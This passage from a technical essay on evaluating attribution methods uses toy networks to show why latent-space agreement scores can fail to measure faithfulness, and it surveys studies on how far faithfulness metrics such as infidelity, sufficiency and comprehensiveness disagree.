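| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 10.05 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Q's distances are 1 for the four pairs that are far apart in the latent space and 0 for the two that are close together. Their Pearson correlation with the latent distances is therefore almost exactly 1. For P, the correct attribution, the correlation is −0.50. Spearman's correlation is 0.87 for Q and 0.00 for P.

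Other ways of comparing the two arrangements give the same verdict. In the latent space, the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0). Q gives those two inputs identical scores, so they are also nearest neighbours under Q, but under P the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (0, 1). The same happens for the other inputs, so with one neighbour each the overlap is 1 for Q and 0 for P. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) pairs neighbour overlap, as a measure of local geometry, with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure of global geometry. If the rows of A and B hold the attributions and latent representations of the inputs, with each column's mean subtracted, then

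$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|A^{\top}B\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 1.00 for Q and 0.01 for P.

Changing the encoder's weight on x₂ from 10 to 0.1 leaves the output equal to x₁, so P is still correct, but every score swaps.

| Measure | P, weight 10 | Q, weight 10 | P, weight 0.1 | Q, weight 0.1 |
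|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Overlap of single nearest neighbours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

One counterexample is enough to show that high latent agreement does not imply faithfulness, but it does not show how often attributions in trained networks have high agreement without being faithful. Knowing why the score was misleading helps to answer that, and there are three separate reasons.

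### One encoder, many heads

We can calculate latent agreement from the latent representations and the attributions alone. The head does not appear anywhere in the formula, although the head decides which hidden units affect the output. If we keep the encoder and replace the head, the correct attribution changes but the latent distances stay the same. These are the Pearson correlations for the correct attribution under four heads:

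| Head | Correct attribution | Latent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| y = h₁ | (x₁, 0) | −0.50 |
| y = 0.1h₂ | (0, x₂) | 1.00 |
| y = h₁ + 0.1h₂ | (x₁, x₂) | 0.50 |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | (x₁, 10x₂) | 1.00 |

A method that always gave the correct attribution would score from −0.50 to 1.00, depending on the head. Q would score 1.00 with every head but be correct for only one. With the last head, the correct attribution is identical to the latent representation. So the score in effect compares every attribution with the one that would be correct if the head weighted all hidden units equally.

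Several heads often share one encoder. For example, one head might be trained to recognise hair colour and another to recognise glasses, both on top of the same frozen image encoder. Correct heat maps for the two heads would highlight different parts of the face, but latent agreement would compare both sets of maps with the same latent distances. The mismatch may be smaller when an encoder and its head are trained together, because joint training, unlike general-purpose pretraining, tends to make the encoder emphasise the features the head uses.

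Agreement with the latent geometry is about the network's internal steps, and the encoder does compute h₂. But Q attributes the output y to x₂, and setting h₂ to zero leaves y unchanged. Q is therefore wrong about y, whether "what the model computes" means the network's internal steps or its input-output function.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

Changing the weight from 10 to 0.1 did not affect the output because the head does not use h₂, but hidden units that the head does use can be rescaled too. For any positive c, ReLU(ca) = c·ReLU(a). If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the unit's contribution to the next layer and the network's function stay the same, but distances along that unit become c times as long. A network's latent distances therefore depend partly on a choice of scale that has no effect on the function it computes.

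Dividing each hidden unit by its range removes the arbitrary scale, and P and Q then both score 0.50. This tie is better than a higher score for the wrong attribution, but it does not show which attribution is right.

Two networks can do the same job with different latent distances. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) describes evidence that a linear map is often enough to translate one network's latent space into another's, with little loss of performance when parts of the two networks are joined. If the map stretches some directions more than others, the distances in the two spaces differ. According to *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026), Euclidean latent distances agree between two models only if the map between them is a rigid motion, such as a rotation or a shift, and the data alone do not guarantee this.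 The paper reports one exception, which Balestriero and LeCun proved for a family of self-supervised models whose representations are whitened, meaning that they are rescaled to have uncorrelated components of equal variance. Those models share a Euclidean metric if they are trained with the same loss on the same data points.

The same paper's more general solution is to measure the distance between two latent points by the distance between the data they correspond to. Under its assumptions, every model then has the same distances, whatever its architecture or training. This is useful for matching two models but a drawback for testing an attribution, because a distance that every model shares cannot show which features one particular model relies on. If we measure the two-feature network's latent distances this way, with ordinary distance between inputs, P and Q tie at 0.50 again, whether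 the weight is 10 or 0.1.

### Swapping the features

Distances between attributions do not depend on which score belongs to which feature. If we swap the two scores of the correct attribution P = (x₁, 0) for every input, the result, (0, x₁), assigns the entire score to the wrong feature. Every distance in the table stays the same, so (0, x₁) gets the same distance correlation as P. At (1, 1), the swapped attribution equals Q and has the same infidelity of 1.

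The correlation would also stay the same if we reversed every sign (turning evidence for the output into evidence against it), added 5 to the first score of every attribution, or multiplied all the scores by 100. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* treats this as an advantage for comparing networks, since the order of the hidden units does not matter. For attributions, however, it matters which input feature gets which score. Shuffling the pixels of a heat map makes it useless, but applying the same shuffle to every map in the dataset does not change latent agreement.

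Switching to another measure of similarity helps little. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) notes that rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, in any combination, preserve cosine similarities, so they cannot change the overlap of neighbours found by cosine similarity. Swapping two features is such a reflection. The Wasserstein distance that Xuan and colleagues used for heat maps depends on where pixels are, so shuffling them usually changes it. But turning every map upside down would not change the distances between maps, even though each map would then highlight the wrong part of its picture.

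The head and the scale of the hidden units affect the latent distances. Swapping features affects the attributions being compared with those distances, so improving the latent distances cannot reveal a swap.

### Weighting latent distances by the head

The most obvious repair is to count each hidden unit only as much as the head does. If the head gives unit k a weight of w_k, the distance between inputs i and j becomes

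$$D_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,(z_{ik}-z_{jk})^2}$$

In the two-feature network, w = (1, 0), so h₂ drops out. The six distances become 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the same as under P. P now scores 1.00 and Q scores −0.50. Rescaling a unit no longer has any effect, because multiplying z_k by c divides w_k by c. If the head changes to y = 0.1h₂, the weights change with it and Q scores 1.00, as it should. But the attribution (0, x₁) also scores 1.00 when y = h₁, because its distances are the same as P's.

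The repair can also fail when hidden units cancel each other. The network y = ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂) − ReLU(10x₂) has the same outputs as the two-feature network, and its head weights are 1 and −1. Squaring the weights makes both 1, so x₂ dominates the distances again. Even with the weighting, P scores −0.50 and Q scores 1.00.

We can allow for cancellation by adding up the weighted differences before taking their size:

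$$D_{ij}=\Big|\sum_k w_k\,(z_{ik}-z_{jk})\Big|=|y_i-y_j|$$

This is a simple case of what *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries* calls pulling back the metric of the output space, or measuring a step in the latent space by the change it causes in the output. P gets 1.00 for both networks. However, with a linear head and a single output, this distance is just the difference between two outputs and no longer depends on how the network represents the inputs internally. It therefore can't distinguish inputs that have the same output for different reasons, which was the purpose of looking inside the network.

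That problem returns in full if the model is y = x₁ + x₂. The features do not interact, so the correct attribution with a zero baseline is (x₁, x₂). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an output of 1, but their correct attributions are far apart. Over the six pairs of binary inputs, the correlation between correct attribution distances and output distances is exactly 0. The attribution (x₁ + x₂, 0), which wrongly credits x₁ with everything, has a correlation of 1.00. The unrepaired score has the same fault if the encoder adds the two features in a single hidden unit, h = x₁ + x₂, because the latent distances then equal the output distances. Two inputs can then have the same representation but need different attributions, as with pictures of the same dog on the left or right.

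### Which published measures are affected

Published measures differ enough that these objections do not apply equally to all of them.

| Measure | Leaves out the head? | Changes if hidden units are rescaled? | Unchanged if features are swapped in every attribution? | Score for a constant attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues' dataset consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undefined |
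| Atanasova and colleagues' comparison of network copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undefined |
| Mersha and colleagues' comparison of attention weights | Yes | No | Yes | Undefined |
| Neighbour overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on how ties are broken |
| Relative representation stability, from Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | 0, the best possible |

The rescaling problem doesn't affect attention weights, because a change that the next layer cancels out doesn't alter them. But attention weights don't show what the rest of the network does with a word. A word can have a large attention weight and contribute nothing if the vector being weighted is zero.

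Rescaling the hidden units does not change relative representation stability either, because it uses the proportional change in each unit. If x₁ rises by 10% from (1, 1), one hidden unit changes by 10%, P changes by 10% and Q does not change (treating 0/0 as no change). The ratio of attribution change to hidden-unit change is therefore 1 for P and 0 for Q. If x₂ rises by 10% instead, the ratio is 0 for P and 1 for Q. The measure takes the worst case, which is 1 for both, so P and Q tie.

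An attribution that never changes gets a ratio of 0, which is better than both of them. Sometimes that score is deserved. For positive inputs, the gradient of the two-feature network is (1, 0) everywhere, which is the correct rate of change. But the constant attribution (0, 1) also gets 0, and it is completely wrong. A distance correlation cannot score constant attributions at all, because the distances between them are all zero and the correlation is undefined. It therefore cannot score the gradient of a linear model, one of the few cases where everyone can agree on the correct answer.

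Relative output stability does take the head into account, because it divides by the change in the output. When x₂ rises by 10%, Q changes but the output does not, so Q's ratio is enormous, while P's worst ratio is still 1. P therefore correctly scores better than Q. But (0, x₁) scores exactly as well as P, and the constant attribution (0, 1) scores better than either.

Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, which compares how the model and the explanation are distorted, depends on where the model's distortion is measured. If it is measured from input to output, the measurement includes the head, and rescaling a hidden unit cannot affect it. If it is measured only up to a hidden layer, the head is excluded and rescaling can affect the result. In both cases, swapping features in the attribution makes no difference if the explanation's distortion depends only on lengths and distances. To detect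 the swap, a test has to perturb a particular feature and check the result against that feature's score, so including perturbations is not enough by itself.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

The two-feature network is artificial, but there is good evidence, much of it from work on probes, that real networks hold information they do not use. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered features that were in the model's word representations but did not affect its answers. They also cite work in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised representations, where the model could not have learned to put it.

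Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends ordinary probing by removing a property from the latent representation, so that a linear probe can no longer recover it, and checking whether the model's output changes. In the two-feature network, setting h₂ to zero removes x₂ and does not change the output for any of the four inputs, so the test correctly indicates that the output does not depend on x₂.

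Madsen and colleagues judge that such methods reduce the number of false discoveries but can still mistake information that is present for information the network uses. Correlated features are one reason. Suppose again that half the inputs are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). A probe can now recover x₂ from h₁ as well, so removing x₂ completely means removing h₁ too. The output at (1, 1) then falls from 1 to 0, as if the network had used x₂.

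Latent agreement is weaker evidence than a probe that the network uses a feature, because it does not reliably measure even whether the feature is present. When the weight on x₂ is 0.1, a probe still recovers x₂ perfectly, but Q's agreement score is −0.50. The score depends on how much a feature moves the latent representation, and a fully present feature can move it only a little.

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar issue, because researchers usually judge them by their error in reconstructing a layer's activations. The supplementary material to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) calls this error a proxy for faithfulness, with no clear relation to the error in the model's predictions. The two-feature network shows how bad the proxy can be. Over the four inputs, the variance of h₂ is 25 and that of h₁ is 0.25. An autoencoder that reconstructed h₂ exactly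 and replaced h₁ with its average would preserve 99% of the variance, but the output would be 0.5 for every input.

The main paper, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), has a more direct parallel to a score that leaves out the head. It studies explanations that describe an image in terms of concepts, such as stripes or wheels. Each concept is a direction in the latent space with a score for its importance. One existing test, ICE-Eval, uses the concepts to rebuild the latent representation and passes the result through the model's final layer, but never uses the importance scores.

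Kumar and Ahuja started with an explanation they knew to be perfect. For each class, they took the final layer's weight vector and used its direction as the concept and its length as the importance. For example, the weights (3, 4) give a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an importance of 5. A latent representation of (1, 2) has a component of 2.2 along that direction, so the class score is 2.2 × 5 = 11. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. If the new importance is 0.5, the explanation implies a class score of 1.1 instead of 11. ICE-Eval still reconstructs the part of the representation that affects the class score, and so still gets 11. It gave the randomised explanation a perfect result on every measure.

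Their own test, SURF, multiplies each concept by its importance and adds up the results. When the importances were random, the rank correlation between these sums and the model's outputs fell from 1.00 to 0.13. The explanation's top class still matched the model's for 97.5% of inputs, so a test based only on the top class would also have missed most of the loss in faithfulness.

### Evidence from targeted changes

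Even the claim that a feature encodes an attribute needs more evidence than a statistical match. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the features of autoencoders trained on two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, to attributes that people had labelled, such as a bird's striped belly. They then made pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute. A feature that encodes striped bellies should switch on when the belly changes from plain to striped and switch off when it changes back. A feature that responds to reeds might match the label just as well if most of the striped birds were photographed among reeds, but changing the belly would not affect it.

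Larger autoencoders gave better statistical matches but tended to do worse when the attributes were changed. Across all the autoencoders, though, the two scores were positively correlated, so the match carried some information. Klotz and colleagues tested only the autoencoder's features. Their test shows whether a feature responds to striped bellies, but a classifier built on the same encoder might still ignore that feature.

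To learn whether a language model uses a feature, one has to change the feature and look at the output. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues did this for ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). They strengthened the feature for a topic in one of four language models, gave the model 210 open-ended prompts, and checked whether its text mentioned the topic. They compared probes and sparse autoencoders with two "lens" methods, which translate a hidden layer directly into the words it would produce if it were the last layer.

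Success varied across features and models. The lens methods did better than probes and autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues think this is probably because probes learn spurious correlations and autoencoder features are often mislabelled. They also cite other researchers who found a mismatch between the features that predict a model's behaviour and those that can be used to steer it. But a failed edit doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, because the edited activations may be off-distribution, and strong edits often made the text incoherent.

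No published study seems to have tested whether attributions with higher latent agreement also better predict the effects of interventions. The closest evidence is indirect. For example, Xie and Al-Moubayed found that attribution methods agreed with one another on autoencoder features far more than they agreed with the effects of editing those features. The case against latent agreement therefore rests on the arithmetic and on the fact that a network can represent information without using it. It is not known how large the problem is in ordinary trained networks, but an experiment could settle much of the question. It would need a network with known ground truth, such as the one with disconnected heads applied to grids of photographs, and a range of attributions from good to bad.

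### A comparison from training-data attribution

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, faced a similar question about training-data attribution, which scores each document in a model's training data instead of each feature of its input. Many of these methods turn each document into a vector, such as the gradient of the model's loss on it, and give high scores to documents whose vectors are similar to that of the output being explained. Researchers can therefore ask separately whether two methods arrange the documents' vectors in the same way and whether they give the documents similar scores.

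Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, using 1,000 documents for each. They compared the arrangements with CKA and the scores with rank correlation, then used each measure to group the methods into a family tree. Trees based on different kinds of measure were only weakly correlated, at about 0.02 to 0.30. Several gradient-based methods produced arrangements very similar to those of a method that also adjusts the gradients for the curvature of the loss, but the correlation between their scores and that method's was negligible.

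For those same pairs of methods, Schoenegger and Roth could still often use one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. They conclude that the methods share information about the documents' relative importance. But they fit the predictor separately for each output, and its weight can be negative, so it does just as well when one method ranks the documents in exactly the opposite order. This could explain part of the difference between the two results.

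This is only an analogy, because the vectors belong to the attribution methods rather than to a layer of the network under test, and none of the comparisons involved a causal test. It still illustrates that two arrangements can match closely while the scores attached to them do not.

### What latent distances are good for

A good stability score is no reason to believe an attribution, but a bad one is a reason to check for a faulty estimate. If a model's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, then an occlusion score, which is the difference between two outputs, cannot change by more than 2L times the change in the input. If the scores for two nearly identical inputs are further apart than that, the calculation is wrong. For methods that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, the likely cause of instability is too few samples. The gradient is an exception, because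 in a ReLU network it can jump at a point where the output doesn't. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues more generally that existing measures pick up random changes in the input that don't reflect how robust the attribution method is, and it questions which inputs should count as similar.

Agreement with latent distances is much stronger evidence of faithfulness when the embedding itself is being explained. An embedding is a latent representation that people use directly, for instance to search for similar pictures. The distance is then the output, so there is no head to leave out. For example, the two-feature network places (1, 1) at a distance of 10.05 from (0, 0). Without x₁ the distance would be 10, and without x₂ it would be 1. The Shapley scores for the distance are 0.52 for x₁ and 9.52 for x₂. Q therefore identifies the right feature for this distance, although it was wrong about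 y, and P does not.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) presents an attribution method that explains why one item, such as a photograph of a bee, is near to or far from a reference item, such as a photograph of a fly or the caption "a flower". The method makes 1,000 copies of the bee picture, hides a random half of each, and measures how far each copy's embedding is from the reference. It then takes the closest 10% of copies and the farthest 10%, and subtracts one set of masks from the other. Regions visible more often in the close copies bring the two items closer together, and regions visible more often in the distant copies move them apart. The bee's wings made it more like the fly, and its stripes made it less so.

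Meijer and Bos checked this by deleting pixels and measuring the distance again. When they started with the pixels that made the bee least like a fly, the distance to the fly fell sharply. When they started with the most fly-like pixels, the distance changed about as little as when they deleted pixels at random. They attribute this to the model already being confident that the picture showed a bee. The experiment is a perturbation test with the distance as the output, so it is a proper test of faithfulness, although deleting pixels still makes the picture off-distribution.

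The other checks were less complete. Under slight changes to the image, the average sensitivity was 0.06 for the bee and the fly and 0.04 for two bees, which indicates that the maps are stable. Randomising the weights layer by layer from the top reduced the correlation with the original map to 0.09 after one layer, and it stayed low. But randomising only a single layer often left the correlation above 0.5, and for one layer it was 0.92. All these figures come from a few hand-picked pairs of items.

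Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, explain a whole embedding without any reference item, label or task. They compute an attribution for each component of the embedding and combine the results into one map. For positive inputs to the two-feature network, the gradient of h₁ is (1, 0) and that of h₂ is (0, 10). Averaging their absolute values gives (0.5, 5), which correctly shows that x₂ has ten times as much effect on the embedding as x₁.

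Bertolini and colleagues also describe how such explanations relate to a particular task. The attribution for the task is a weighted combination of the attributions for the components. With a linear head and gradients, the weights are the head's. For y = h₁ they are 1 and 0, so the combination is 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) = (1, 0), which is correct for y. The maps of the whole embedding and of the output are each correct for what they describe, and the head converts one into the other.

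## How well the tests agree with one another

There are dozens of scores to choose from besides latent agreement. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), the review behind DFKI's catalogue of metrics, found 362 publications that introduced or used automatic measures of explanation quality. It sorts the measures into 41 groups by how they work. It also classifies them by the type of explanation, by how much the evaluation depends on its context, and by seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (which is close to faithfulness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 measures.

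Many tests are available, and several comparisons have found that their scores don't usually rank attribution methods in the same order, so a method's rank can depend on which test is used.

### Several scores for the same attributions

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues compared three faithfulness scores on five tabular datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). For each dataset, they trained a linear model and a three-layer network. They computed attributions with Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, using four baselines for each method, and added random scores as a control. Repeating this three times gave 39 sets of attributions per network. Each linear model had 42 sets, because the researchers could also include the correct attributions, which are each feature's weight times its value.

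The team found little consensus among the rankings of attribution methods from three scores. PGI (prediction gap on important features) perturbs the k highest-ranked features and measures the average change in the prediction. The ablation score perturbs features in ranked order and tracks how fast the model's performance falls. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one method's attributions with the shapes from all the other methods, without altering any inputs, and the method closest to the rest ranks highest.

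PGI's own rankings were inconsistent. On a spam-detection dataset, the best baseline for Integrated Gradients changed twice as k increased, once after 11 features and again after 41. With Gaussian noise as the perturbation, random scores ranked above Integrated Gradients with a baseline of feature medians. Barr and colleagues acknowledge a different fault in bottleneck distance. If most candidate attributions are poor, the one most like the others will probably be poor too.

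In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran a larger comparison on images. They applied 14 scores to nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random noise, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with two classifiers and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of methods that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

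When the faithfulness scores used black to fill in missing pixels, no two of them were significantly correlated for all three combinations of classifier and dataset. The most strongly correlated pair on ImageNet, two scores that both correlate attributions with drops in the output, had correlations of 0.82 on one classifier and 0.73 on the other. Changing the fill could also change how a single score ranked the methods. For Pixel Flipping, which closely resembles the deletion score, the correlation between rankings with different fills was sometimes below 0.2, so more than 40% of method pairs swapped order. Selectivity, which removes whole patches, was the only faithfulness score for which this correlation stayed above 0.85.

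*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that evaluates 17 attribution methods with 20 scores. Eleven of the scores measure faithfulness, six (including relative representation stability) measure robustness to small changes in the input, and three measure how complex the map is. The data were photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three network designs for each type. The benchmark covers 7,560 combinations of data, network, method and score, and the team released all 326,790 attribution maps and 378,000 score values.

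For each attribution method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks from all the scores of one type varied less than random ranks would. They ran the test on nine combinations of image dataset and network, using a significance level that random ranks would reach about 10% of the time. Averaged over the 14 methods that apply to every network, the faithfulness scores agreed significantly in 44% of cases and the robustness scores in 40%. The faithfulness scores agreed in all nine cases on Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, and in none on occlusion. For ResNet-50, the ranks from the faithfulness scores had an average standard deviation of 3.35, compared with about 4.0 for random ranks from 1 to 14, so the scores agreed only a little more than they would by chance.

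The complexity scores agreed in every case, and Stassin and colleagues also found correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 between two of them. These scores measure only properties of the map, such as how much of the total attribution is in a few pixels, so their agreement doesn't show whether the map is faithful to the network.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many scores, taking each score's median over networks and datasets, ranking the methods on each score, and averaging the ranks. This reduces the influence of any one odd score, but the average rank should be reported with its spread, because a method that ranks 1st on one score and 14th on another has the same average, 7.5, as one that ranks 7th and 8th.

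Rankings also change from network to network. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight methods on 13 trained image classifiers, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. The rankings diverged widely across networks, datasets and removal orders, and ROAD's way of filling in pixels made them no more consistent than simple fills. Yet they hardly changed between checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during one training run. The differences between networks are therefore not just noise. They need not be a fault in the test either, because a method's own error can depend on the network. Grad-CAM's averaging error, for example, is larger in networks whose gradients vary more across the picture.

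### One model, three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines disagreement between two criteria as rank-non-equivalence, which means that for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. One such case is enough, so the definition doesn't measure how often criteria conflict in practice.

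They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict in this way, using a model with four features. All four are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. These are the outputs that matter:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but feature 1 | 8 |
| All but feature 2 | 17 |
| All but feature 3 | 18 |
| All but feature 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
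| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Three attributions compete. Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, and the other two criteria keep or remove the two highest-scoring features.

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B = (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
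| C = (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A has the best infidelity because its scores equal the drops in output from removing each feature alone (20 − 8 = 12, 20 − 17 = 3, and so on). But keeping only its top two features gives an output of 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. B has the best sufficiency because keeping only its top two features gives an output of 7. C has the best comprehensiveness because removing its top two features leaves only features 1 and 2, which lowers the output by 19. Feature 1 adds 12 to the output when the other three features are present but very little when only feature 2 is, so these criteria measure different things about it.

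Shanklin and colleagues describe each criterion by the altered inputs it uses, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form. They advise justifying each of the three choices by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose, and they try this out on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse someone credit.

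Such a notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons with the largest Shapley values, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that this profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the applicant was refused instead of approved and the regulator's guidance suggests comparing applicants with people who only just passed. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for this but used a more favourable profile in their illustration.

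The choice of Shapley values is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice listing the two largest reasons names late payments and recent applications. But correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the whole 4. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

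Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this case, where the pair works like AND, but it would give neither factor any credit when a pair works like OR. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, so their advice can rule out some evaluations but does not always narrow them to one.

### Testing a test

People need evidence that a score is sound before they rely on it. Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires, since they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They distinguish reliability, whether a test gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures what it should. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applies this distinction to attribution scores and treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

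In their scheme, each image acts as a rater who puts the attribution methods in order, using the score under examination. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the raters agree:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, alpha is 0.6. An alpha of 1 means the attribution methods rank in the same order on every image, and an alpha near 0 means the orders look random. A second check reverses the roles of images and methods, testing whether the images that score poorly with one attribution method also score poorly with the others.

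A low alpha is not always evidence against the score, because attribution methods have different weaknesses and may well have trouble with different images. A high alpha is also weak evidence that the score measures faithfulness, since a score that ranked methods alphabetically would rank them the same way for every image and have an alpha of 1.

Deliberately corrupting attributions is a more demanding check. MetaQuantus (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a score stays steady under minor disturbances and changes under severe ones. Barr and colleagues took the correct attributions for a logistic regression on synthetic data and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs. A good score should get steadily worse as more attributions are misplaced, but only the ablation score did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half of the attributions were misplaced, and PGI moved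 up and down.

PGI may have failed because it adds small noise to features, which tests their weights, whereas the "correct" attributions in this experiment were contributions (weight times value). In a linear model, a feature with a weight of 5 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.5, while one with a weight of 2 and a value of 1 contributes 2. But adding the same small noise to each changes the output 2.5 times as much for the first feature.

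The result of this check also depends on which attribution the experimenter starts with, as the two-feature network with output y = x₁ shows. Latent agreement gives the correct attribution P a Pearson correlation of −0.50 and the wrong attribution Q a correlation of 1.00. Swapping Q's explanations of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) lowers its correlation to −0.50, so latent agreement seems to work. But the same swap raises P's correlation to 1.00, even though it makes P wrong. The check therefore reveals that the score is faulty only if the experimenter starts with an attribution known to be correct.

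Dummy maps can test a faithfulness score without a known correct attribution. Stassin and colleagues expected every score to rank their three dummy maps near the bottom, and none did so consistently. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity gave the random map a good rank with ResNet-50. Another score ranked the central bright spot first on one dataset and last on another. That result is less serious, because objects in photographs are often near the centre and a bright spot there can cover the right pixels by luck. This doesn't explain the random map's good rank, which may arise because scattered black pixels disrupt the classifier faster than black patches do. The random map also did well on the weight randomisation test, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument about noise.

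The most direct check is whether a score ranks attribution methods correctly on a model whose correct attributions are known. AttributionLab did this and found poor agreement when the fill was off-distribution and good agreement otherwise. Passing this check shows only that the score works for that model, fill and definition of "correct". None of these checks can establish that a score is valid for a network whose correct attributions are unknown, though several can show that it is invalid.

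### Invalid scores or different properties?

If two questionnaires both claim to measure anxiety but their results are unrelated, at least one probably doesn't measure anxiety. Some researchers have applied this reasoning to tests of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who used reliability tests from psychology and found that scores for image attributions do not all measure the same notion of fidelity. They also quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who concluded that some fidelity measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

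Shanklin and colleagues think that most of the disagreement comes instead from different ways of reading the scores. They say everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of scores has no definite meaning until someone decides how to read it. It could be read as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, or as a claim that the top features are enough to produce the output, and each criterion tests one reading. Barr and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare choosing a criterion to choosing a measure of a classifier's accuracy, which also depends on the application.

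Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria differ in the quantity they define, not in how precisely they estimate it, because their framework reproduces each existing criterion exactly. But reproducing a formula cannot show whether its inventors cared about that quantity or used it as a rough substitute for another. For example, someone who computes sufficiency by deleting words usually wants to know whether the remaining words are enough evidence, not how the model handles broken sentences. For that person, the gap of 44 percentage points that Basu and Chakraborty found between deleting and replacing words is largely measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of replacement value could count as a difference in either the quantity defined or the precision of the estimate.

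Models without interactions can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the output is a sum of one-feature functions and every test replaces features with the same baseline values. Replacing any set of features then lowers the output by the sum of their contributions. The true contributions have an infidelity of 0, and their top k features have the highest comprehensiveness and the lowest sufficiency of any k features. All three criteria therefore rank the correct attribution first or tied for first. If a score ranks another attribution above the correct one on such a model, either the score is faulty or it measures the effect of something other than replacement, as PGI does when it adds noise.

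When features interact, some conflict between scores is unavoidable and doesn't count against a score. But random noise is not a good explanation of a trained classifier under any definition of faithfulness, so a score that ranks noise highly has failed for that network and that fill. Tests on trained networks and photographs of real objects involve both interactions and off-distribution fills, so the comparisons by Klein and colleagues and by Stassin and colleagues mix the two kinds of disagreement in unknown proportions.

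### An evaluation plan for one classifier

A hospital that uses a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays might want heat maps that would reveal cues like the metal token another classifier relied on. The staff could test for the token without attributions, by pasting it into X-rays of healthy patients and seeing whether the score rises. They need attributions to find cues that nobody has thought of, so the evaluation has to cover the whole image.

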